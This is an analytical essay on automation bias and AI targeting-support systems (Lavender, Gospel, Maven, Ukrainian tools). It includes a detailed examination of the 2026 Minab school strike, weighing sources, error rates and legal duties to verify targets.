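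Readers of an inquiry know how the attack ended, which makes the right clues stand out. They notice the climb and the civil code at once, but the crew encountered them amid gunfire, unanswered warnings, a recent intelligence report and the memory of USS Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft had hit by mistake the year before. Diagnoses such as confirmation bias are especially vulnerable to this hindsight. If Ahmadi's car had held a bomb, readers would probably have considered the same interpretation of the video skilled analysis. A fairer test would mix the Kabul video with recordings of real attackers and show them to analysts who did not know which was which.

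The choice of which events to investigate also distorts the picture. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly forces in the 2003 campaign at 18 per cent, a rate the Army called unacceptable. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* gives consistent figures, with nine Iraqi missiles apparently shot down and two friendly aircraft destroyed, or two errors in eleven. Somebody who read only the accident reports would think the system was always wrong, and even the 18 per cent leaves out every friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked and did not fire on.

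The missing cases matter most for automation bias, because when a crew overrules a wrong label, there is usually no wreckage and no inquiry. Petrov's false alarm became known because so much was at stake. Without records of other such cases, nobody can tell whether Patriot operators caught most of the computer's mistakes and missed two, or caught hardly any. Accident reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, as with the readout that kept picking up signals from Bandar Abbas. To learn how often operators catch such failures, a force would also have to keep and review recordings of the attacks it called off.

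## Targeting-support systems used in Gaza, Ukraine and by the United States

Armed forces keep most details of their targeting software secret, so outsiders rely on official statements, a few named officers and a larger number of anonymous ones. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that without privileged access it is difficult to identify the precise part a system played in a particular attack. Officials can describe a system's design with authority but have little reason to volunteer how tired staff use it. Anonymous officers may know this, but readers cannot check what they saw or how typical it was.

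| System | Inputs | Output | The person's task | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel (Israel) | Intelligence about places | Structures to consider attacking | Compare the proposal with her own identification | Official statements; anonymous officers on daily use |
| Lavender (Israel) | Records about people, such as phone use and contacts | A rating of how likely someone is to belong to an armed group | Decide whether the person is a lawful target | Anonymous officers, whose account the military disputes |
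| Where's Daddy (Israel) | Location data on people already listed as targets | An alert that a person is at home | Decide whether to attack the house | Anonymous officers |
| Delta (Ukraine) | Drone video, satellite images, sensors, reports from troops | A shared map of friendly and enemy positions | Interpret the map and confirm targets | Official statements and users |
| Kropyva (Ukraine) | Positions that soldiers enter, maps, weapon data | A map and firing calculations | Confirm the target and order fire | Developers and users |
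| Maven Smart System (US) | Satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted signals, intelligence reports | Labelled objects, ranked target lists, proposed units and munitions | Validate the labels and approve the attack | Named officials and officers |

### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, nominates structures as targets. In a November 2023 statement on its website, the Israeli military wrote that the system extracts intelligence quickly and automatically and makes recommendations to analysts, with the goal of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. A match is reassuring only if the analyst reaches her conclusion separately, because an analyst who sees the recommendation first can achieve a complete match by accepting everything.

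In an interview before the war, Aviv Kochavi, Israel's chief of staff until January 2023, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, whereas the system produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. Because this account comes from a named commander, it is good evidence of how many targets the system generated, but it does not show how many of them were military objectives.

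Most of what the public knows about Lavender, software that rates people, comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said the software compares records on most of Gaza's population with those of known fighters and gives each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They also said that at one stage it had identified 37,000 potential targets, a figure that Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, repeats in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

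One officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Three dozen such reviews take 12 minutes, so the number of targets cannot explain why he spent so little time on each, unless he had a great deal of other work. He may have thought that a longer look at the same records would add nothing, or his superiors may not have wanted one. In either case, it would be hard to argue that a more careful check was not feasible.

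The 10 per cent error rate comes from the same officers. They told Abraham that staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them right, and that the military then authorised wide use of the system. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people with a loose connection to an armed group or none. That number is only a rough guide, because the sample came from early in the war and the list kept changing.

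The Israeli military denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

On the last point, both accounts could be true, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. The accounts do conflict over whether Lavender makes predictions. The officers' version seems more likely, because Ynetnews also reported that an intelligence unit had sampled the system's predictions to arrive at the 90 per cent figure. Only the military's logs could show how common the 20-second review was.

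Commanders' choices may explain more of the outcome than the software does. An officer told Abraham that the number of people on the list depended on where someone set the threshold for counting a person as a Hamas operative. Lowering the confidence threshold adds names and generally increases the share that are wrong. Commanders also set a limit on harm to bystanders. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said its methods remained lawful.

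These choices make automation bias only a partial explanation. It can explain why an officer trusts the machine too much and believes that every name is right when one in ten is wrong. But a commander who knows the error rate and accepts it in order to attack more people has made a decision about civilian lives, which better training in how software fails would not change.

Where's Daddy sends an alert when a person already on the list enters his home. Abraham's sources said the alert could come hours before the attack, and that bombs had sometimes hit a house after the man had left. Even an accurate alert creates a problem for proportionality. A man is easier to find at home, but an attack there endangers the whole household, and his wife and children are most likely to be home at night. In Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official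 who worked on civilian protection, describes the same difficulty with American night strikes.

### Ukraine's shared maps and artillery apps

Ukraine's best-known systems mainly help units share what they see. Delta, which grew out of volunteers' work and was later adopted by the Ministry of Defence, puts drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and troops' reports on one digital map. Kropyva, another volunteer project, lets gunners use a tablet to mark enemy positions, share them with other units and receive the calculations they need to aim. GIS Arta also suggests which gun is best placed to fire. The public descriptions come largely from the ministry, the developers and soldiers who like the tools, so they are better evidence of what the tools do than of how often they mislead users.

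Relying on Kropyva's arithmetic is reasonable, because the calculation has a right answer and a drone can show the gunner where his shell landed. The main weakness is the target position, which somebody has to type in. A tank symbol entered at dawn may still be on the map at noon, when the tank has gone and a farmer is in the field. Two drones reporting the same tank can also make it look like two. Users have complained about copying positions by hand between programs that do not exchange data, which can introduce mistyped coordinates. They have also complained about jammed connections. Kropyva can work without a connection, but its user then sees older information.

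Ukraine has also added automatic detection. In 2024 the ministry said its Avengers software, which detects vehicles in video, was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Nobody can judge from that figure how far an operator should rely on the software without knowing how many of the detections were decoys, wrecks or tractors.

American staff also used software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to intelligence, to find targets for Ukraine. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) reviews a 2026 history of the project by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who drew on hundreds of interviews. Kraus writes that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began passing "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces in the spring of 2022. These packages often gave an object's elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The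 corps sent 70 on some days, and its daily record was 267.

The Ukrainians therefore decided on attacks using detections that American staff had reviewed with their own army's software. The Ukrainians could not easily question the analyst or inspect the image. The imprecise location may have helped, though, because a Ukrainian crew would often have had to find the object itself before firing, which would have given the crew newer evidence than the American staff had.

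One American officer told Manson that his review of Maven's output was a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." This may reflect automation bias, but if he was looking at clear pictures of howitzers, a second each might have been enough. The quotation would be much stronger evidence of bias if an audit had shown that he also accepted decoys.

Targeting-support tools had an easier task at the front in Ukraine than in Gaza. A tank or a howitzer is a military objective by its nature, it looks different from most civilian vehicles, and few civilians drive there. Even so, Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered Maven in Ukraine. In Gaza, Lavender rated people who often wore no uniform and lived among civilians. A good record of finding armour in Ukraine would therefore be little reason to trust software that rates people in Gaza.

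### How the Maven Smart System supports an attack

Project Maven began in April 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it but left after employees protested in 2018. Palantir later built the main platform, the Maven Smart System, which displays the output of the programme's detection software together with other intelligence.

The Maven Smart System first combines data from many sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models then look for objects in satellite images and live drone video. The display puts yellow boxes around possible targets and outlines friendly forces and no-strike sites, such as schools and hospitals, in blue. Analysts can tell the system what to search for, and they confirm or reject its labels.

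Next the system helps to plan the attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained this stage at a Palantir conference in March 2026. The software identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and suggests a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. An officer can select a target and a way of attacking it by clicking on a screen. Stanley said that this replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders previously had to consult.

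From late 2024 the platform also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, until the Pentagon barred the company and turned to other companies' models. According to Klare, users could ask the system to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and propose new targets within minutes.

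The Maven Smart System thus performs all the functions that Blanchard and Bruun distinguish. It describes when it draws a yellow box, and recommends when it proposes pairing a target with a unit. The pairing resembles the task in which Rovira and colleagues found that wrong recommendations from a fairly reliable aid did more damage than wrong information. Ranking targets by strategic importance goes further, because it bears on the military advantage that a commander must weigh against civilian harm.

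Having 179 sources on one screen can also make a target look better supported than it is. If an old database lists a building as a barracks, and a map and a target list both draw on that database, the screen may show three matching entries that all rest on one piece of evidence, which may be years out of date. A targeter can discover this only if the system shows where each entry came from.

CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement. Gathering files from nine programs into one saves time without removing any thought. Their commander decides whether staff use that time to judge each target more carefully or to judge more targets. Officials have mostly praised the ability to judge more targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said of the war against Iran that AI tools let leaders decide "faster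 than the enemy can react". The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The usual evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with technology companies. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) relays Bloomberg's account of a 2020 exercise. An AI program scanned satellite images of a base in North Carolina, proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

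*Building the Tech Coalition*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the main public source on the exercises. It compares the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people with the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the report found that the corps had matched the older cell, which many considered the most efficient in American military history. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency that took over much of Maven, later said the small team had outperformed the older cell.

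This comparison has a named source and concerns a real organisation, but it is between an exercise and a war. The staff of 2003 had to deal with an enemy who hid, aircraft that broke down and civilians who moved. They also worked with 2003 communications and computers, so not all of the reduction in staff is due to AI. Most importantly, the comparison measures how many targets a cell could process and does not establish that the 20 people made as few mistakes as the 2003 staff.

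Army Times quotes the report's higher goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, and Airwars reports that Whitworth said in 2025 that Maven could already make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". At that rate, 20 people working without a pause would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision, and a cell of 2,000 would have two hours. Many of the decisions would be quick dismissals of trucks and sheds, which would leave more time for the rest, but dismissing an object also takes judgement if the label might be wrong.

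### What the accuracy figures measure

Bloomberg's 2024 report gave the best-known figures for Maven's accuracy. Officers of the 18th Airborne Corps said that the software correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's own analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. The officers used the system and had no obvious reason to make it look worse than analysts. But they did not publish a test, and their figures do not include how often the software marked something that was not a target.

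Manson's book also gives figures for earlier versions of Maven. According to Kraus, more than half of their detections in 2017 and 2018 were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises a later investigation, reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10 per cent. The two figures may measure different things, since the first is the share of detections that were wrong and the second may be the share of objects that the software found.

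Software that scores lower than an analyst can still be useful. Suppose that 1,000 images each contain a tank and analysts have time to study only 200. If they recognised 84 per cent of the tanks in those images, they would find 168. Software that scanned all 1,000 images and found 60 per cent of the tanks would mark 600, and if the analysts then recognised 84 per cent of those, they would confirm 504. This optimistically assumes that the software and the analysts do not find the same tanks difficult, but some overlap would not eliminate the gain.

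A force looking for tanks can accept missing 400 of them if it finds many more than before. If software with the same performance counted the civilians around a target, it would miss four in ten, and an officer who relied on its count would underestimate the expected harm. A detection rate that is good enough for nominating targets may therefore be much too low for deciding that a street is empty.

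All these figures are old. Developers have since retrained the models many times, and computer vision has improved greatly, so one cannot assume that Maven still identifies only 60 per cent of tanks. Officials' later figures mainly concern speed and use. Whitworth said in 2025, for example, that the number of users had more than quadrupled since early 2024. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her the system's errors could be controlled fairly well, but she thought this claim "needs to be continually tested".

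### Did civilian harm fall?

Supporters of Maven expect it to save civilians. Bot Mutiny reports that a Palantir spokesperson called the company's technology critical to protecting them. One member of the Maven team claimed on LinkedIn that the ten people killed in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. But the analysts in that case misunderstood things they had already seen. Another member of the team, after recalling a case of friendly fire, argued to Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The Patriot that classified a British Tornado as a missile is evidence against this.

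A correct detection can contribute to harm, as a strike in Syria shows. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, draws on Manson's book and an NPR interview with a survivor, Barakat. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most surveillance was trained on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm worker on his way home from an olive press, lost an arm. Two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

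If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people inside. Without that detection, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. The software improved detection but not identification, like the thermal sights that reveal more farmers for a patrol to mistake for fighters. The public record does not show what else the commander knew or how long he had to decide, so it does not establish that he trusted the software too much.

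A single strike cannot show whether Maven raised or lowered civilian harm overall. Shabibi therefore compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia from the two years before and the two years after the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the results.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
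| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Much of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. More strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for 19. The share of harmful strikes rose from about nine in 64 to just over 30 in 153, which could be partly chance. If strikes were independent, random variation alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

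The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Before then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. His administration loosened those standards and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. They began about nine months before Maven arrived, so Shabibi's "before" period covers both strict and loose rules. Comparing those nine months with the period after December 2017 would be a better test, though the numbers would be small.

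Operators did not begin to rely on Maven as soon as it arrived. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". They later found that it could sometimes help them spot people and vehicles. Some of the strikes after December 2017 were therefore carried out without Maven's help, but the military keeps secret which ones used it, so outsiders cannot tell them apart.

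Later events fit the view that political decisions determine the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 American attacks in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years and at least 190 in the first part of Trump's second term. Maven spread through the armed forces under Biden while strikes in Somalia fell. Axadle describes an investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, that reviewed 884 air operations in four countries. It also linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept.

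None of this supports the claim that Maven made strikes safer. If Maven had quickly halved the share of strikes that harmed civilians, and nothing else had changed, about 11 of the 153 strikes would have harmed civilians. Airwars documented at least 30 that did. The loosened rules may, however, have hidden a real benefit. Shabibi fairly concludes from his data that there is no evidence the technology reduced harm. But the investigation's title links the introduction of AI to increased harm, which could lead readers to a stronger conclusion than the data support.

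### What the official records leave out

Researchers could settle some of these questions if the US military recorded when it used AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later acknowledged killing him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

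When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a Central Command spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the command had no way of knowing whether this strike was among those Moore had described. If so, the lack of any indication is weak evidence that AI was not used, because the command's records may not show when it was. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not cover the technology used to choose targets.

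Such records are possible. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff kept that notice on a product when adding it to a target folder, an investigator could at least find out which folders contained machine output. Establishing automation bias would require further records, including the software version, the score it gave, and what the reviewer opened before approving the target.

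The records of harm are also incomplete. The Intercept (2020) found that in the first half of 2019, US Africa Command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in Somalia that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command acknowledged no civilian casualties there for all of 2019. At the time, it accepted only two civilian deaths from more than a decade of operations, those of a woman and a child killed in April 2018. An analyst who used the official figures to assess Maven's effect would have found almost no civilian harm before or after its introduction.

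A low official count can reflect how the military investigates as well as what happened. Africa Command reviewed reports that strikes near Jamaame in November 2025 had killed 10 to 12 civilians, and concluded that the evidence did not show it was more likely than not responsible. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, citing Al Jazeera, notes that the command did not specify whether it had interviewed relatives, hospital staff or other witnesses. Ground fighting in the area at the same time makes it hard for anyone to attribute each death.

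Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Anyone who repeats Shabibi's comparison for the 2026 strikes will have to take death counts from local reports and monitors such as Airwars.

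## The school strike in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) puts the first air strikes at 9.45 that morning and, citing the provincial governor, the strike on the school an hour later. It was a Saturday and the pupils were in class. A Bloomberg investigation, published in September by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

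Other sources give different death tolls. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), citing UN and Iranian officials, puts the total at 168 dead, so someone may have confused the total with the number of children. Iranian authorities have also said that at least 175 people died.

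The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials have told reporters enough about it to trace the mistake from an old database entry to the launch.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show it inside the compound in 2013, and behind a fence with its own entrance by 2016. Just Security, an online law journal, reports that the watchtowers were also removed, three public entrances opened and the walls painted blue and pink. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website, and a Reuters investigation found that it was active on social media. The IRGC kept a naval installation less than 100 yards away.

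An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the tool was not linked to the official target database, MIDB, a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times but did not update its entry, which still described it as an IRGC facility.

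NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. An image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground, so either the image was older than reported, it was too poor to show them, or the people who looked at it did not recognise a school. In that last case, a newer image might not have helped unless someone also asked what the building was now used for.

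In February 2026 the Pentagon told its staff to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. Analysts hurried to update thousands of records. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of a CNN report from July, reports that they began with mobile targets and whatever most endangered American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Fixed sites came later, and many of their entries were more than ten years old when the bombing began. This order made sense for protecting troops, but it gave commanders a reason to postpone attacks on sites whose records analysts had not yet updated.

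CNN's sources said the target-development system displayed warnings on such entries that the information was years old and needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve a target with this warning before staff could add it to the strike list. Two of the sources said commanders gave that approval for the sake of "expediency".

Staff loaded the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

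No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials blamed the lack of a review on the cuts and on a decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's reviews were never compulsory, though they had become routine. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme behind the reviews, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were.

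Such a review might not have caught the mistake, but a map of civilian life around the base would have drawn on evidence from outside MIDB. A lawyer or commander who saw only the target folder had the same wrong label as everyone before them.

### Whether staff relied on Maven to warn them

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on a target. If staff therefore assumed that an unflagged entry was current and did not check its date, they made an omission error. Skitka's students made the same kind of error, but their aid was supposed to announce events, whereas it is disputed whether anyone should have expected warnings from Maven.

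The same staff could also have made a commission error by accepting the site because Maven recommended it. Public accounts do not make clear whether the software or the staff using it ranked the site highly. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

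The omission error could have contributed to the deaths only if the people who expected warnings handled this target, Maven gave them none, and they skipped a check they would otherwise have made. The officials said only that some personnel expected warnings. Staff with a thousand targets to finish might have skipped the check whatever they believed about the software, in which case correcting their mistaken belief would not have prevented the deaths.

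CNN's account fits automation bias less well. If it is right, senior commanders had a correct warning from a machine and overrode it. That is not an omission error, and it is not quite algorithm aversion either, because the sources said the commanders wanted speed, not that they thought the warning was wrong. They may also have seen the warning too often for it to be very informative. Suppose 600 of 1,000 entries carried the same warning and three of those 600 were civilian buildings. About one flagged target in 200 would be a serious mistake, but commanders could not tell which ones from the warning alone. They would need to check the flagged targets or leave them out, and the warning's lack of detail would not justify attacking all 600.

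Both accounts could be true, because they concern different software and probably different people. A senior officer may have cleared the warning in the target-development system. Staff may then have seen the target in Maven without a warning and assumed it had passed a check. This is conjecture, but investigators could test it by looking at what each system displayed on the day of the strike.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were directly involved in the investigation, so they were well placed to know what it had found. But they could not share everything, and readers can't tell how many witnesses described relying on Maven or whether any had worked on the Minab strike. The witnesses were presumably questioned after they knew about the children. A junior officer has an obvious reason to say he expected the software to catch the error, and a commander may prefer that explanation to one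 in which he overrode a warning. Officials who opposed Hegseth's cuts have a reason to emphasise the missing civilian-harm team.

The officials described an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than one decisive mistake. Even if they were all honest, their account could not establish how much each failure mattered. Estimating how much Maven contributed would require records of what the software showed about the entry's age, who opened the entry and for how long, and what Central Command had taught its staff about Maven.

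### Human error, and what Palantir was responsible for

The first official accounts did not blame software. Two sources told Reuters (2026) in March that the people who prepared the target packages appeared to have used outdated intelligence. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* quotes the preliminary inquiry as denying that technology caused the misidentification and calling it a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime".

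In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed those who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

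According to his sources, people normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can have software compare satellite images of the site pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether anyone requested this for Minab. An obvious weakness of the procedure is that the software examines a site only after a person has noticed something odd. Running it on every fixed target would probably have flagged the new wall and entrances, though an analyst would still have had to work out that they belonged to a school.

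This is a good argument for change detection, but we can learn little from it about the software Central Command was using. Maven had the wrong label and, as far as anyone has reported, did not flag it. A tool that searches for contradictory evidence may well catch an old error, while one that mainly organises what is in the database can pass the error on faster.

Palantir's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

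Even if Palantir is entirely right, staff could still have shown automation bias, because it does not require a malfunction. A program may do what its contract specifies while an officer relies on it for something else. Automation bias is also a human error, so the accounts from March and September conflict less than a reader would expect from their headlines.

It is unclear why the staff expected a warning. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with its researcher Marta Bo, offers a possible explanation. She states that platforms of this kind let planners choose their datasets, and include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If Maven had such a function, the staff's expectation was reasonable, and investigators should ask why no warning appeared. If it did not, somebody should have told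 the users. Bo spoke in March, before the officials described the expectation, and she cited reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that used Claude.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions check for factors that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said they had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody can tell how far to rely on the functions without knowing how many errors they missed.

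The additions could also strengthen the expectation that the officials criticised, that Maven will warn staff, because staff now have better grounds for it. Suppose that 20 targets on a list are civilian buildings and that staff would find eight of them unaided, leaving 12. If the new functions find ten and staff stop looking, ten remain. If staff keep looking and find the same proportion of the rest as before, six remain. If the functions find only five and staff stop looking, 15 remain, three more than without the new functions.

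The Pentagon has also turned to AI for civilian protection. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. The assistant may save specialists time, but Central Command had hardly any specialists left to use it.

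### What was feasible to check

Customary law requires the United States to do everything feasible to verify a target. In Minab, verification was about as feasible as it can be in war. The building could not move, it had been in American files for years, and the United States had chosen when to begin the attack. The checks required commercial satellite images and an internet connection, and could be done without flying a drone over Iran.

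These checks would still have taken time. If an analyst spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, comparing a recent image with the entry and searching for the address, the work would take 500 hours, or two and a half eight-hour days for a team of 25. The military might reply that it had several thousand records to update, and that a delay would have lost it the advantage of surprise. It may also have lacked trained people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told reporters that targeting was a moribund career field and that he could barely fill its posts in 2017. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

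Commanders could also have excluded unchecked sites from the first attack. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* found that guided weapons hit 12 other structures in the adjacent compound. Holding back the strike on the school building until someone had checked it would have lost little of the surprise and probably little of the military effect, so it is very hard to argue that no further check was feasible.

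Identifying the school would not have settled whether the rest of the attack was lawful. A wall separated about 260 pupils from a naval base. A commander who knew that would have had to consider the risk to them from each nearby strike, and whether to attack at night, when the classrooms would presumably have been empty.

Lawyers and human rights groups mostly agree on precautions. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), Washington director Sarah Yager said that the preliminary findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The organisation based this on the failure to take all feasible precautions, whether or not anyone meant to hit a school. Joseph Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), considers the failure to obtain current intelligence before striking a fixed site an independent breach of Article 57.

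Völkerrechtsblog argues that when a force builds AI into its targeting, the duty to verify extends to the system's accuracy and reliability. Bo likewise thinks that using old data in a platform that planners could have configured to require newer data would itself breach the duty to take precautions. On this view, which resembles Wolf's argument about precautions at every stage, Central Command had to find out what Maven would flag before letting staff rely on its flags. An individual analyst might then be excused for a mistaken belief about the software, but the command would be held responsible for it.

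The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found that the school was the intended point of impact, not collateral damage. According to the Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and, separately, in Lamerd.

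The legal term "indiscriminate" includes attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. It can therefore apply to a missile that hit the exact building its planners had chosen, because the school was not a military objective. The mission's report is not binding, and its standard of proof, reasonable grounds, is lower than the one a criminal court would need for a conviction.

Individual guilt is much less certain. Bo accepts that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but says that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks it would be hard to argue that the targeteers neither intended to attack civilians nor consciously accepted the risk of doing so. The public evidence does not justify suggesting intent, because it is consistent with people sincerely believing an old file.

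Whether anyone consciously accepted the risk depends on who saw which warning. An officer who approved the target despite an alert that its entry was old knew the entry might be wrong, but he may have thought the risk was wasting a missile on an empty building, not hitting a school full of children. An analyst who assumed that Maven would warn him may have seen no risk, which points to negligence at most. CNN's account is therefore more serious for the commanders than the over-reliance account is for their staff, and investigators would need to establish which account applies to each person.

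### The American response

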